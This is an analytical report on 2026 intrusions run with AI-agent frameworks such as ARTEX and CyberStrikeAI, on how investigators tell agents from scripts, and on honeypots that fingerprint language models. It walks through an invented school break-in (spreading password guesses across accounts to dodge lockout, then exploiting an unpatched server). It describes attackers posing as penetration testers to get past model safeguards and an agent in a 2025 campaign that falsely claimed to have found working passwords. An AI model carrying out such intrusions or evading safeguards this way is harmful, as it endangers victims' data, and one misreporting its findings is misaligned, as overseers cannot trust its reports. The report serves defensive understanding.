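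CISA concluded that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attackers' work, but not their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. In a social media post quoted in ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), the FBI likewise described "familiar techniques at machine speed". Familiar defences should therefore still work, but an organisation that relied on being too small or uninteresting to attract a skilled intruder has lost some of its protection.

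### An invented break-in

Suppose a music school with forty teachers keeps its pupils' records on a server that only computers on the school's network can reach. The server's software has a known flaw, but the school has put off installing the patch because outsiders can't connect to the server. One of the teachers uses the school's name and the current year as a password.

On Friday evening, a person gives a framework the address of the school's website and the goal of copying the pupils' records, then goes out for dinner. The agent finds an enrolment form, a webmail system and a login page for teachers who work from home. It tries the enrolment form first because it accepts input from strangers. The form's software is up to date, so several known attacks fail.

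The agent gives up on the form and tries the webmail. It works out the teachers' login names from the names listed on the website. The webmail system locks the first account after a few wrong guesses, so the agent tries other accounts until it guesses a password correctly. In that teacher's mailbox it finds a welcome message from the school's IT manager that explains how to connect from home and where to find the pupils' records. The same password works for the home connection.

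The agent can now reach the server. It recognises the outdated software and picks a known exploit, but the first attempt fails because the server's settings differ from those the exploit was written for. The model uses the error message to correct the request, and the next attempt works. By the time the person comes home, the framework has copied the records and written a summary. The person then decides whether to sell the data, blackmail the school or send the agent back in.

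An ordinary scanner running outside the school's network would have found the webmail login page but not the records server. A human intruder could have taken all of these steps, but might not have thought a music school worth an evening's work. The school's IT manager could reasonably have rated the weak password and the missing patch as minor problems, because neither alone exposes the records. The FBI describes the same pattern in real attacks, in which agents quickly chain several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control.

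### ARTEX

The NCSC names two examples of publicly available tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. ARTEX is a multi-agent system. The user connects a language model, and ARTEX then creates a group of agents for different hacking tasks, according to *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026). For example, one agent could map a network while another tests logins. This division lets the agents work in parallel, and the FBI warned that it allows small groups to run several intrusions at once.

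ARTEX has no language model of its own. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the outside models that users can plug in. The Flash models of the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on ARTEX installations controlled by attackers. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of capability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the task as a penetration test.

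Cost matters because the framework calls the model in every round of the cycle, and an intrusion can take many rounds. Some attackers pass this cost to others by using stolen access keys for AI models. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal such keys and then used them to run the search for more.

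Because ARTEX relies on outside models, even an old copy can become more capable if its user connects a better one. A model's provider has some control over attacks that use the model, since it can refuse suspicious requests or close an account. But the user can then switch to a provider with weaker safeguards, or run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, where no provider can intervene.

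A developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing platform GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI. Greig gives August, but the FBI found that attackers were using the tool by August at the latest, which fits July better. Within ten weeks ARTEX had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 "stars", GitHub's bookmarks, which only roughly indicate how many people had copied it.

On 8 October, after security firms had linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean banks, the developer withdrew it. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) quotes the accompanying statement. The developer said that the original aim was to help organisations test and improve their security, and that there would be no more public versions. The developer also opposed any illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it. In a passage that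 Cox quotes, the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". The tool's design is not evidence for or against that claim, because programs for authorised tests and for break-ins need almost the same features.

### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is older than ARTEX. Its GitHub page, quoted in Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, advertises more than 100 security tools, an "intelligent orchestration engine" that coordinates them, predefined roles and specialised testing skills. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, traced the software to a developer in China who it believes has some ties to the Chinese government. Such ties would not mean that the government commissioned the tool or directs its users.

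The first prominent case dates from early 2026, when an attacker with AI assistance broke into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the boundary between a company's network and the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks, but the evidence for this is indirect. According to SC Media, Team Cymru saw 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, and one of them had also communicated with hacked FortiGate devices. The attacker therefore probably had the tool, but it is not clear from this which parts of the attack the tool performed. The suspected attacker was a Russian speaker, so a tool's country of origin is a poor guide to who is using it.

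Later reports tie the software more closely to attacks. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described the security company TrendAI's analysis of a campaign against targets in Japan. In December, Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider that gave the intruder access to subscriber records, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

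The NCSC has not said which tool the attackers used in any of the Swiss cases. It mentions ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only when discussing the general spread of such software. The attackers may have used ARTEX, but CISA names three other frameworks that attackers have used (Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike), and they could also have built a private one. *FBI warns autonomous AI frameworks target government* (Reyes, 2026) lists the Swiss attacks alongside several that did involve ARTEX, so a reader could easily conclude that ARTEX was behind them all.

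### What people still decide

The NCSC wrote that the attackers acted "with the assistance of an AI agent". Headlines have tended to leave out the attackers. Netzwoche's translates as "AI agents attack ten Swiss institutions", and Inside IT's describes AI agents attacking critical Swiss infrastructure. A subheading in *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) goes further, with the words "Without a Human in the Loop", although the article's first sentence mentions limited human involvement.

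Officials attribute much of the work to the software. The FBI wrote in November that ARTEX requires "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", and called the attacks "largely automated" in its December notice. Amazon's security chief, quoted by Greig, also described operations with minimal human intervention.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), reporting on the FBI's December notice, says people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. Reyes, writing for another news site, also says humans direct the campaigns. This is plausible, but it should not count as an FBI finding, because the technical part of the notice covers the agents' behaviour and does not discuss who picks the targets. The two sites also don't confirm each other, since both were summarising the same article in The Hacker News.

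Other sources give better evidence of human direction. The FBI says ARTEX needs somebody to set an objective. The Straits Times reports that CrowdStrike concluded the person behind the South Korean bank attacks was most likely a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Google also describes agents as carrying out attacks "on behalf of threat actors".

All this is compatible with a high degree of automation. The attacker chooses what to go after, pays for the model and decides what to do with whatever is stolen, but the agents choose the steps in between, including which system to try first, which tool to use and what to do when it fails. Supervision within an intrusion is probably loose, because a person who attacks many organisations at once can't approve every action. They can still check the results now and then and correct or stop the agents.

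Even the choice of target can be partly automatic. An attacker might name a particular university, or might ask for any organisation whose web form has a certain flaw. In the second case the agent finds the victim, and the attacker chooses the target only in the sense of setting the criterion. This would fit Valnegri's account of the attack on the Università della Svizzera italiana, which describes agents that search constantly.

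It is unknown how the attackers and their agents divided the work in the Swiss cases. The NCSC's word "assistance" could describe an attacker who used an agent only to find a weak spot and did the rest by hand, or one who typed a single sentence and left the rest to the agent. The NCSC uses the word "independently" only in its general description of the frameworks. It may not know how the work was divided, because a victim's logs record the requests that reached its systems, not the instructions the attacker gave the framework. Nothing the NCSC has published suggests that an agent began an attack without a person's instruction.

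### The same software in testers' hands

Unlike an intruder, a penetration tester has the owner's permission, but the software has no reliable way to check a user's claim that the target has agreed to a test. A company that trained its model to refuse everyone who makes this claim would block honest testers as well as attackers.

Testers have a lot to gain from agents. Google wrote that human limits used to restrict the scale of cyberattacks, and the same limits apply to tests. A tester with a few days will concentrate on the most important systems. According to the FBI, however, ARTEX is particularly good at finding ways in through neglected ones, such as supplier portals and old services. In its December notice, the FBI added that conventional tests take place only periodically and measure resistance to attackers who work at human speed. It recommends automated testing, so that organisations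 find the routes through their networks before attackers do. At the music school, a tester's agent could have found the weak password, the welcome message and the unpatched server in one evening.

Attackers benefit more than defenders, however. An intruder needs only one route into a system, while the owner has to close all of them, and a test helps only once somebody acts on the results. Testers also have to supervise the agent more closely than criminals do, because they must stay within the agreed scope. If the agent finds a supplier's password in the school's mailbox and uses it, the tester has broken into a company that never gave permission.

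Dual use also complicates any count of the tools, because researchers and testers run ARTEX too, as ThreatRoundup pointed out. At least a tenth of the ARTEX installations that researchers found online operated alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, but the purpose of most of them is unclear. The paid researchers in the Swiss postal case also used an AI agent legitimately.

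ARTEX stayed in circulation after it was removed from GitHub. It was open source, so anyone could download the complete code, and users run it on their own computers with someone else's model. The developer could delete the original page but could not recall or switch off the copies. The FBI found that ARTEX persists in archived copies, localised variants, forks (copies that other people develop further) and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. Cox spoke to several people who were still offering it for download. The title of Cox's newsletter, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026), comes from a refusal to take a copy down.

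CyberStrikeAI followed the same course. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the tool's open-source version in November after attackers abused it, but independent forks remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). Withdrawal ends the original developer's updates, and unmaintained software gradually stops working well, but somebody else is likely to take over maintenance of tools with this many users.

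## How can anyone tell that an AI agent carried out an attack?

The NCSC has not explained how it knows that AI agents took part in the Swiss attacks. In its notice of 24 November, it stated as fact that the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks but gave no evidence, as YAC News pointed out. Its December statements, as Netzwoche and Inside IT reported them, gave numbers, sectors and outcomes but did not explain how anyone had recognised an agent.

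The NCSC may have confirmed the attacks by comparing the victims' logs with a list of traces that it considers typical of AI tools. It has such a list, because it shares "technical indicators for detecting attacks by such AI tools" with operators of critical infrastructure. The notice's term "agentic offensive framework" fits this explanation, because it refers to a specific kind of software, which would be odd to infer from the speed of an attack alone. Some victims may also have identified the agent themselves, as the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) did. In that case, "confirmed" could mean anything from a thorough check by the NCSC's analysts to a decision that the victim's account was credible.

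The office has a reason to be discreet, since attackers would learn from a public list of traces what gives them away. But other agencies have disclosed more. The FBI published indicators for ARTEX, and Italy's cyber emergency team named four tools that attackers had used there, according to YAC News.

### Traces of a known tool

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as an internet address or a file name, that defenders use to recognise a known tool or attacker. If a victim's logs show connections from an address where somebody runs ARTEX, that is a good reason to suspect that the attacker used ARTEX. Researchers can find many such addresses because users often leave the tool's control page, or console, open to the internet. By early November, they had found more than 1,600 exposed consoles, according to the FBI. The NCSC said that the number of AI agents accessible over the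 internet had almost doubled since October. This may rest on a similar count, but the NCSC has not published the count or the method.

A match shows that the tool and the attack shared a server, but it doesn't prove that the tool carried out the attack. The evidence linking CyberStrikeAI to the FortiGate break-ins has this weakness. An attacker can run several programs on one server, and a rented server may have a different customer a week later. Some traces are also not specific to AI agents. The FBI found that intruders using ARTEX installed freely available remote-control programs, but people who break in by hand install them too.

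The absence of a match is weak evidence too, because a private or heavily modified framework may leave traces that aren't on any list. This could distort the Swiss count, since if the NCSC's indicators mainly describe ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, operators who search with those indicators will mostly find those two frameworks.

### Speed and changes of method

The FBI wrote in an alert that some intrusions with ARTEX went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours. A skilled person who got lucky could match that. The alert also describes checks of stolen cloud credentials that took less than a second each, which is too fast to do by hand but possible with an ordinary script. Speed is therefore good evidence that a program was used, but it does little to show that the program contained a language model.

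Extreme speed can be evidence against an AI agent. A language model usually needs a few seconds to read a result and write its next request, so a long series of different steps with no pauses looks more like a prewritten script. But fast requests don't rule out an agent, because it can start a scanner that sends hundreds of them in a burst. Stronger evidence of an agent would be bursts separated by short pauses, with each burst depending on what the previous one found.

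Agents may also be recognisable by their mistakes. In Corriere del Ticino's *Gli agenti IA?* (2026), Stefano Zanero, a professor of computer security at the Politecnico di Milano, said that victims currently feel as if dozens of rather drunk and not very good hackers were attacking them. The intruders get in somewhat at random, but they are numerous, cheap and persistent. An agent can make a new mistake at each target, whereas a script tends to repeat the same one. This is one expert's impression, though, and many human hackers also make clumsy mistakes.

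Changes of method, which the NCSC singled out in its notice, are better evidence. According to Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026), Italy's cybersecurity agency similarly observed that agents can adapt their components as they go and even write malicious code in real time to get past defences. Human intruders adapt too, but they can't respond to unexpected obstacles within seconds, hour after hour, in dozens of networks at once. A script can respond that quickly, but only to obstacles its author foresaw.

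In the invented break-in at the music school, the most informative evidence would be the length of the pause between the failed attempt on the records server and the corrected request. If it lasted five seconds, a person probably didn't write the correction, but if it lasted five minutes, a person may have written it, perhaps after pasting the error message into a chatbot. In that case, a language model would have helped with the attack without an AI agent being involved, and the pause would be the only sign of the difference in the school's logs.

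### Evidence from the attacker's side

A victim's logs record only the effects of the attacker's decisions. Investigators learn much more if they can see the attacker's own records, which careless attackers sometimes leave exposed. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites one such campaign, in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the attacker's session logs and configuration files. The files showed that the language model was DeepSeek and the software around it was Hermes Agent.

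Logs of this kind can contain the goal the person typed, every action the model requested and each result. Investigators could therefore use them to establish how the attacker and the agent divided the work. They would still have to match the times and addresses with those in the victim's logs, because an exposed server may hold records of a different attack or a harmless test. They also can't count on finding such a server.

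The company that runs the language model may hold similar records, because the framework's requests to the model describe the attack as it happens. Anthropic used such records when it exposed an espionage campaign in 2025. But the requests may be misleading, for example if the user presents the target as a client who has agreed to a test. The account may also belong to somebody whose access key the attacker stole. If the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer, no provider has any records.

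Swiss investigators may also have trouble getting an AI provider's records. Many attackers who use ARTEX rely on DeepSeek's models, and a Swiss request to a Chinese company might take a long time or produce nothing. None of the published accounts of the Swiss cases mentions an exposed server or a provider's records.

### Decoys that expose language models

Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system that looks worth breaking into but contains nothing of value. Almost anyone who tries to get in is therefore an intruder or a researcher. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) hid instructions in a honeypot for any language model that might read them. A script ignores such instructions, and a person has no reason to obey them, but a language model may treat them as part of its task and reveal itself. Reworr combined this test with an analysis of response times. In about three months,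 the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, and Reworr classed 8 of them as potential AI agents.

Eight agents in 8.13 million attempts is about one in a million, and when agents are that rare, even a very good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a test catches every agent and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the other attempts. It would flag the 8 agents and about 81 other attempts, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Agents are surely more common now than in 2024, which makes each alarm more credible. If one attempt in a thousand came from an agent, 99% of the same test's alarms would be correct. A Swiss company can therefore tell little from a suspicious log entry without some idea of how common agents are among its attackers.

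Hidden instructions have also become less reliable, because developers increasingly train models to resist them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys that require the intruder to do something revealing to get what it wants. One decoy appears to offer access keys for a company's systems. To get them, the agent has to state which model it is and write short texts, such as a record explaining a change to the system. Models write these texts differently, so the researchers compare the wording with samples from known models.

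They measure how useful each requirement is by the average "total variation distance" between the responses of two different agents, which ranges from 0 to 1. For two agents with response probabilities *P* and *Q*, the distance is ½ Σ|*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, summed over all possible responses *x*. If a form offers only "repair" and "update", and one agent picks "repair" 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, the distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The distance is 0 if the two agents give each response with the same probability, and 1 if their responses never overlap. It is usually much closer to 1 for a paragraph of free text than for a menu, because there are so many ways to write a paragraph.

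On two decoys, the method identified the correct model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to identify the "harness", their term for the tools, instructions and control loop around the model. This is roughly what the NCSC calls a framework. The decoys tested, for example, how long the harness waits for a slow response and whether it hides passwords from its own model. If an agent tries to log in with a blanked-out password, its harness evidently hides passwords. These tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names they gave became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

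These results are impressive, but the method assumes that an agent is attacking and only identifies which one, whereas the question in the Swiss cases is whether an agent was attacking at all. Its text classifier picks the closest of the known models, so it would also assign a model to a text that a person had written. *Say Shibboleth* describes an earlier system, Trace, that identified the model family from commands on a decoy in 98% of sessions, but Trace also chose from a fixed list, which had seven models. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) has the same limit. It identified the model behind web-browsing agents from what they did on a page, and its best F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong identifications, was 96% across 14 models. The study assumed that somebody had already detected the agent, and its data contained no people or ordinary bots.

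*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) is more relevant to the Swiss attacks. It compared the timing, network traffic and browser behaviour of AI web agents with traces from people and three conventional crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically), all given the same instructions. An investigator needs this kind of comparison, but the study focused mainly on agents that copy website content without permission. An agent that breaks into a server may behave quite differently.

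Decoys also can't show what happened on a system that had none. If a bank's decoy detects an agent, that isn't evidence that an agent stole files from a university the next day. Some agents recognise decoys and avoid them, so an untouched decoy doesn't prove that no agent was there. Nothing published suggests that decoys helped identify the agents in the Swiss attacks.

### The log evidence from USI

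USI is the only Swiss victim whose reasons for blaming AI agents are public, and few details have been published. Its operating director, Alan Valnegri, blamed AI agents in Corriere del Ticino on 20 November, while the forensic analysis was still in progress. The reason, according to Netzwoche's summary of SRF's December report, was that the system logs pointed to an automated attack, because the intruder had accessed all the files simultaneously.

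Simultaneous access is good evidence of automation. If the server held one form for each of the roughly 8,000 people the university warned, a person opening one every ten seconds would need about 22 hours to open them all, while a simple program fetching twenty at a time, at one second per batch, would need less than seven minutes.

But the program could be an ordinary download script. Copying every file in a folder is easy to automate, and criminals were doing it long before language models existed. An agent might use the same script, because having a model process 8,000 files one by one would be slow and expensive. The copying would then leave the same traces whether a person or an agent ran the script.

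Investigators can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that an attacker used an agent rather than a script. They multiply the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is with an agent than with a script. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance of an agent. If simultaneous access occurs in 90% of thefts by agents and 90% of thefts by scripts, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. But suppose the logs also show that the intruder corrected a failed request within seconds to suit the error message, which happens in 60% of agent attacks and 5% of script attacks. The ratio is 12, so the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% chance of an agent. The calculation shows why the break-in is more informative than the copying.

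The university's specialists could therefore learn most from the requests that came before the theft. A script written for this form software would send much the same sequence of requests to every organisation using the software. An agent would be more likely to try things that fail, read the responses and adjust to details specific to USI. If there were separate intrusions on 9 and 17 November, identical sequences would suggest a script. Different routes to the same files would fit an agent better, although a person could also have revised the script in between. A match with a known framework's server would also strengthen the case for an agent.

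The disruption that alerted the university fits the noisy, clumsy behaviour the FBI and Zanero describe, but a badly written script can also crash a form system. USI may have better evidence it has not published. The published evidence gives reason to suspect an AI agent, but the logs show only that the theft was automated.

### Automation, AI and the attacker's identity

News reports often conflate three findings that each need separate evidence: that a program carried out the steps of an attack, that a language model chose those steps, and that a particular person or group was responsible. An investigator could be certain that an attack was automated without knowing whether a language model was involved, or could identify the model, the framework and even the version without knowing who was responsible.

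Pasquini and colleagues describe this as the difference between who is behind an intrusion and what is carrying it out. Identifying the model and framework can help to connect attacks, for instance if a rare combination turns up at two companies in the same week. A common combination is much less useful. The FBI found that a variety of attackers use ARTEX, so traces of it at two Swiss victims don't show that the same attacker hit both.

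The postal case, which involved paid researchers, is the clearest example of why identifying the tool doesn't establish whether an intrusion was a crime. Signs of an agent also don't mean that the attacker was unskilled. Zanero told Corriere del Ticino that competent attackers who guide their agents currently get the best results.

The published evidence supports the three findings to very different degrees:

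| Case | A program carried out the steps | A language model chose the steps | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USI | Strong: simultaneous access in the logs | Plausible: the published log evidence fits a script equally well | Unknown |
| Postal sector | Strong: the NCSC counts it as an AI-agent case, and the researchers could explain their method | Strong, for the same reason | Paid researchers, not publicly named |
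| The other reported cases | Probable: rests on the NCSC's word | Probable: rests on the NCSC's word | Unknown |

The NCSC's claim deserves some weight because the agency has a team that analyses incidents, exchanges information with foreign partners, and can compare reports from several victims. It has also had time to withdraw the claim, but has repeated it with higher numbers. However, nobody outside the agency can check the identification, and it may be less certain for the failed attacks, because the intruder never got far enough to leave traces inside the system. For those attacks, the evidence probably consists of the requests that reached the login page or web form and the addresses they came from.

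The NCSC does not claim to know who was responsible. Schütz told SRF in November that this was unclear, according to YAC News. The office could make it easier to judge whether language models were involved by stating in how many of the twelve cases it found traces of a known framework, and in how many it relied on the intruder's behaviour or the victim's opinion. It could do this without naming a victim or publishing its indicators.

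## Were the Swiss attacks part of a wider wave?

The Swiss attacks were very probably part of a wider wave, in the sense that many attackers began using the same kind of software at about the same time. In the autumn of 2026, attackers also used AI agents against organisations in Italy, South Korea, Japan and the United States, in several cases with ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, the two tools the NCSC named in its notice. No authority has publicly linked the Swiss cases to any of these campaigns, and there is no public evidence that a single group was attacking one country after another.

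### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, a year before the Swiss attacks, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points. The agent also made things up, for instance claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

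Those attackers had to build their own framework around Claude Code and present the attack to the model as a security company's legitimate test. By the autumn of 2026, an attacker could download a finished framework and switch to another model if the first one refused to help.

### Italy, South Korea, Japan and the United States

CSIRT Italia, the emergency team of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, published its warning on 23 November, a day before the NCSC. According to YAC News, it described campaigns in which agents compromised many systems within a few hours. The headline of Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) presents this only as something agents can do, so "a few hours" may be a general estimate and not a measurement from the Italian cases.

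Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* lists the four tools that the Italian agency named: ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness – Red Team. In the last, a coordinating agent plans the attack and assigns tasks to five others with separate roles, such as finding vulnerabilities or making sure the attackers can return later. The agency was particularly worried about attackers without much organisation behind them. According to Sky TG24's summary of its argument, the results of a traditional campaign depend closely on the skill and resources of the people involved, but agents let a weaker group reach far more victims than its own abilities would allow.

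The FBI attributes the theft of personal information about some 67,000 people in South Korea to financially motivated attackers who used ARTEX against financial institutions. That is about eight times the number of people the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) had to warn. Greig wrote that ARTEX was also implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. TrendAI found another tool, CyberStrikeAI, in a campaign in Japan.

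The US agency CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to Skinner. ThreatRoundup pointed out that the FBI did not name victims or give a number of incidents. Punto Informatico lists the CIA, three other US agencies and the European Commission as targets of attacks with ARTEX, but the FBI has not confirmed that list.

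### ConnectWise and the 2,250 tenants

The largest campaign abroad, among those with a published count of targeted organisations, hit customers of ConnectWise, an American company that sells software to IT service providers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data out of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, so it needs standing permission to enter each customer's "tenant", the organisation's own area of Microsoft 365. The service signs in with application identities, which are accounts for programs instead of people. An attacker who obtains these can try them on one customer after another.

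Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026) says that on 17 October ConnectWise reported unauthorised application identities associated with its cloud backup service and suspended it. The service was fully back in operation on 28 October. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026), Microsoft assessed that the group had used ARTEX since at least September to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations.

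Two copies of the FBI's alert of 13 November differ on what happened to the customers. In one, the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. In the other, it "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the same number. The second copy is a reprint published on 19 November by a local American news site, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). It otherwise follows the alert almost word for word, and a local news site had little reason to rewrite one technical phrase, so the FBI most likely corrected the alert within a few days. That would make "attempted sign-ins" the current wording. This is an inference from two copies, but the later version also matches Microsoft's finding, as EconoTimes reported it.

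The group tried to sign in to 2,250 tenants but could have entered far fewer. Some attempts did succeed. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) reported that, according to IT service providers, the attacker had used compromised credentials to gain access to tenants. The headline of *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* (Palmer, 2026) also refers to "unauthorized access".

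### Could the same attackers have hit Switzerland?

The Swiss attacks could have been part of a wider wave, but there is little reason to think so. YAC News noted that the NCSC made no link between its cases and the Italian campaigns, although the two warnings appeared a day apart and both named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. These tools are so common that the overlap does not suggest a single attacker. The NCSC says it is in constant contact with international partners, so it may well have looked for better evidence of a link, such as a shared server. It may have found none, or found some and kept it confidential.

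The attackers abroad also seem to have had little in common except the software they used. CrowdStrike suspected a 26-year-old of the South Korean bank attacks, while Microsoft blamed a state-aligned group for the attack on ConnectWise's customers. According to Greig, Amazon described both the thieves of AI access keys and attackers who used deepfakes to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

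Some of the campaigns may overlap, however. According to ThreatRoundup, CrowdStrike linked ARTEX attacks on more than 200 organisations in October to a group it calls Vapor Panda. Security companies give groups their own names, so these organisations may include some of the "hundreds of organisations" in Microsoft's account of Storm-0940. Adding the two figures could count the same organisations twice.

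The Swiss cases were the first that the NCSC confirmed, but earlier ones may have occurred. The FBI says ARTEX was being used maliciously by August, three months before the Swiss announcement. An attacker who was trying hundreds of organisations in September had no obvious reason to leave out Switzerland. A Swiss victim at that time might have missed the break-in, or noticed it without looking for signs of an agent. The USI attack began on 9 November, more than two weeks before the NCSC confirmed any case. The order of the announcements is therefore weak evidence of which country the attackers reached first.

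### Are the tools spreading?

As part of its evidence that the threat had shifted, the NCSC said the number of AI agents accessible online had "almost doubled since October 2026", but it did not publish a count. Researchers outside the agency have published counts for ARTEX, which also suggest an increase.

In early November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the security company Censys had found 1,465 computers on the internet with exposed ARTEX consoles. TechRadar reported more than 1,400, and the FBI more than 1,600. These counts are probably not all independent, because Greig attributes the FBI's figure to Censys too.

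The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a much higher figure, based on research by the security company Intezer. The researchers searched records of automated visits to internet addresses for the small icon that ARTEX consoles show in a browser tab. Most versions of the tool, including renamed ones, still use that icon.

| What the researchers counted | ARTEX consoles |
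|---|---|
| First seen between 1 June and the removal from GitHub on 8 October | 831 |
| First seen after the removal, up to 24 November | 7,596 |
| All consoles seen between 1 June and 24 November | 8,427 |
| Online in the final week | about 4,200 |
| Reachable for 30 days or more | 1,458 |

The number of exposed consoles seems to have somewhat more than doubled after early November, from between 1,465 and 1,600 to the 4,200 seen in the final week. This comparison is rough because a full week of records includes consoles that a snapshot misses, and the two groups of researchers used different data. Comparing the total of 8,427 with the Censys figure would wrongly suggest fivefold growth. The Censys figure covers consoles exposed at about one time, while the total includes every console seen over nearly six months, half of which stayed reachable for eight days or less.

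How well "almost doubled" describes the growth depends on which date in October the NCSC started from. Researchers had seen only 831 consoles by 8 October, so at least five times as many were online in late November as on that date. But if new consoles then appeared at a steady rate, the running total would have been about 4,600 at the end of October. The final total of 8,427 is 85% higher, which fits the NCSC's wording. The agency may also have included older tools that were growing more slowly. Its claim is modest compared with the researchers' figures for ARTEX.

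Removing ARTEX from GitHub evidently did not stop its spread. An English translation appeared there the same day. Researchers had found fewer than ten new consoles a week in August, but found between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. The removal did not necessarily cause this growth, because news about the attacks on banks was drawing attention to the tool at the same time.

### Why consoles are not attackers

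A console may belong to a criminal, but many belong to researchers and professional testers. The Hacker News' figures count internet addresses, so they don't show how many attackers there are. Thirty students who each installed the tool for a security course would add thirty consoles to the count, and one criminal who moved to a new server every week for two months would add eight or nine.

The figures also miss attackers who hide their consoles behind a firewall. For this reason, the FBI considers the true number of installations likely to be "significantly higher". Careful criminals are probably harder to find than curious beginners, so the exposed consoles may not be representative.

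A console's language is also weak evidence of who controls it. Of the consoles whose page title researchers could read, 80% were in Chinese and 19% in English. But the original tool was in Chinese, so someone in Zurich who installed that version would have a Chinese console.

A growing number of consoles is therefore good evidence that more people have the software, but only indirect evidence that more people are attacking with it. Even if the share of users who carry out attacks stayed the same, nobody knows how many attacks each one carries out. One console running continuously against hundreds of targets could do more harm than a thousand that were each used once.

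### How fast are the intrusions?

The most specific public figure on speed still comes from the FBI, which reported that some intrusions with ARTEX gained privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The FBI attributes this figure to the same outside source it cites for the ConnectWise attack. The fast intrusions may therefore have been the work of one capable group and be weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same tool.

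The word "some" also makes the statement imprecise. It would still be true if an agent got into one organisation in two hours and needed four days for each of the next nine. To show that agents are faster than people, researchers would need the typical time, including failed attempts, and a comparison with human intruders on similar systems. The NCSC has published no times for the Swiss cases. At USI, at least eight days passed between the first and the last known access.

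Other evidence concerns individual steps. The headline of an earlier report, linked in Kovar's article, gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the ConnectWise attack. At that rate, trying each of the 2,250 tenants once would take less than fifty seconds, but an ordinary script could do the same. According to The Hacker News, the security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 copies of ARTEX and found that the agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes, which is closer to the NCSC's concern. A defender who blocks one address may therefore gain very little time.

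The greatest change may be how many intrusions one attacker can run at once. Suppose every attempt takes three hours, whether a person or an agent makes it. One person would need 600 hours, or fifteen 40-hour weeks, to try 200 organisations. Twenty agents working in parallel would need 30 hours. Each attempt would still take three hours, but most of the organisations would be attacked much sooner, and a small one near the bottom of the list could no longer rely on the attacker running out of time before reaching it.

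A faster intrusion matters to a victim if it finishes before anyone can respond. The FBI found that ARTEX generates noisy traffic, which may set off alarms, but leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. If a company checks its alarms every morning, its staff have at least one chance to step in during an attack that takes two days, but none during one that starts at eight in the evening and takes three hours. Cutting the time to one hour would make no difference to that company. Three hours is therefore fast enough to justify the NCSC's warning about shorter response times, even if some skilled people can work just as quickly.

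### More successes or a higher success rate?

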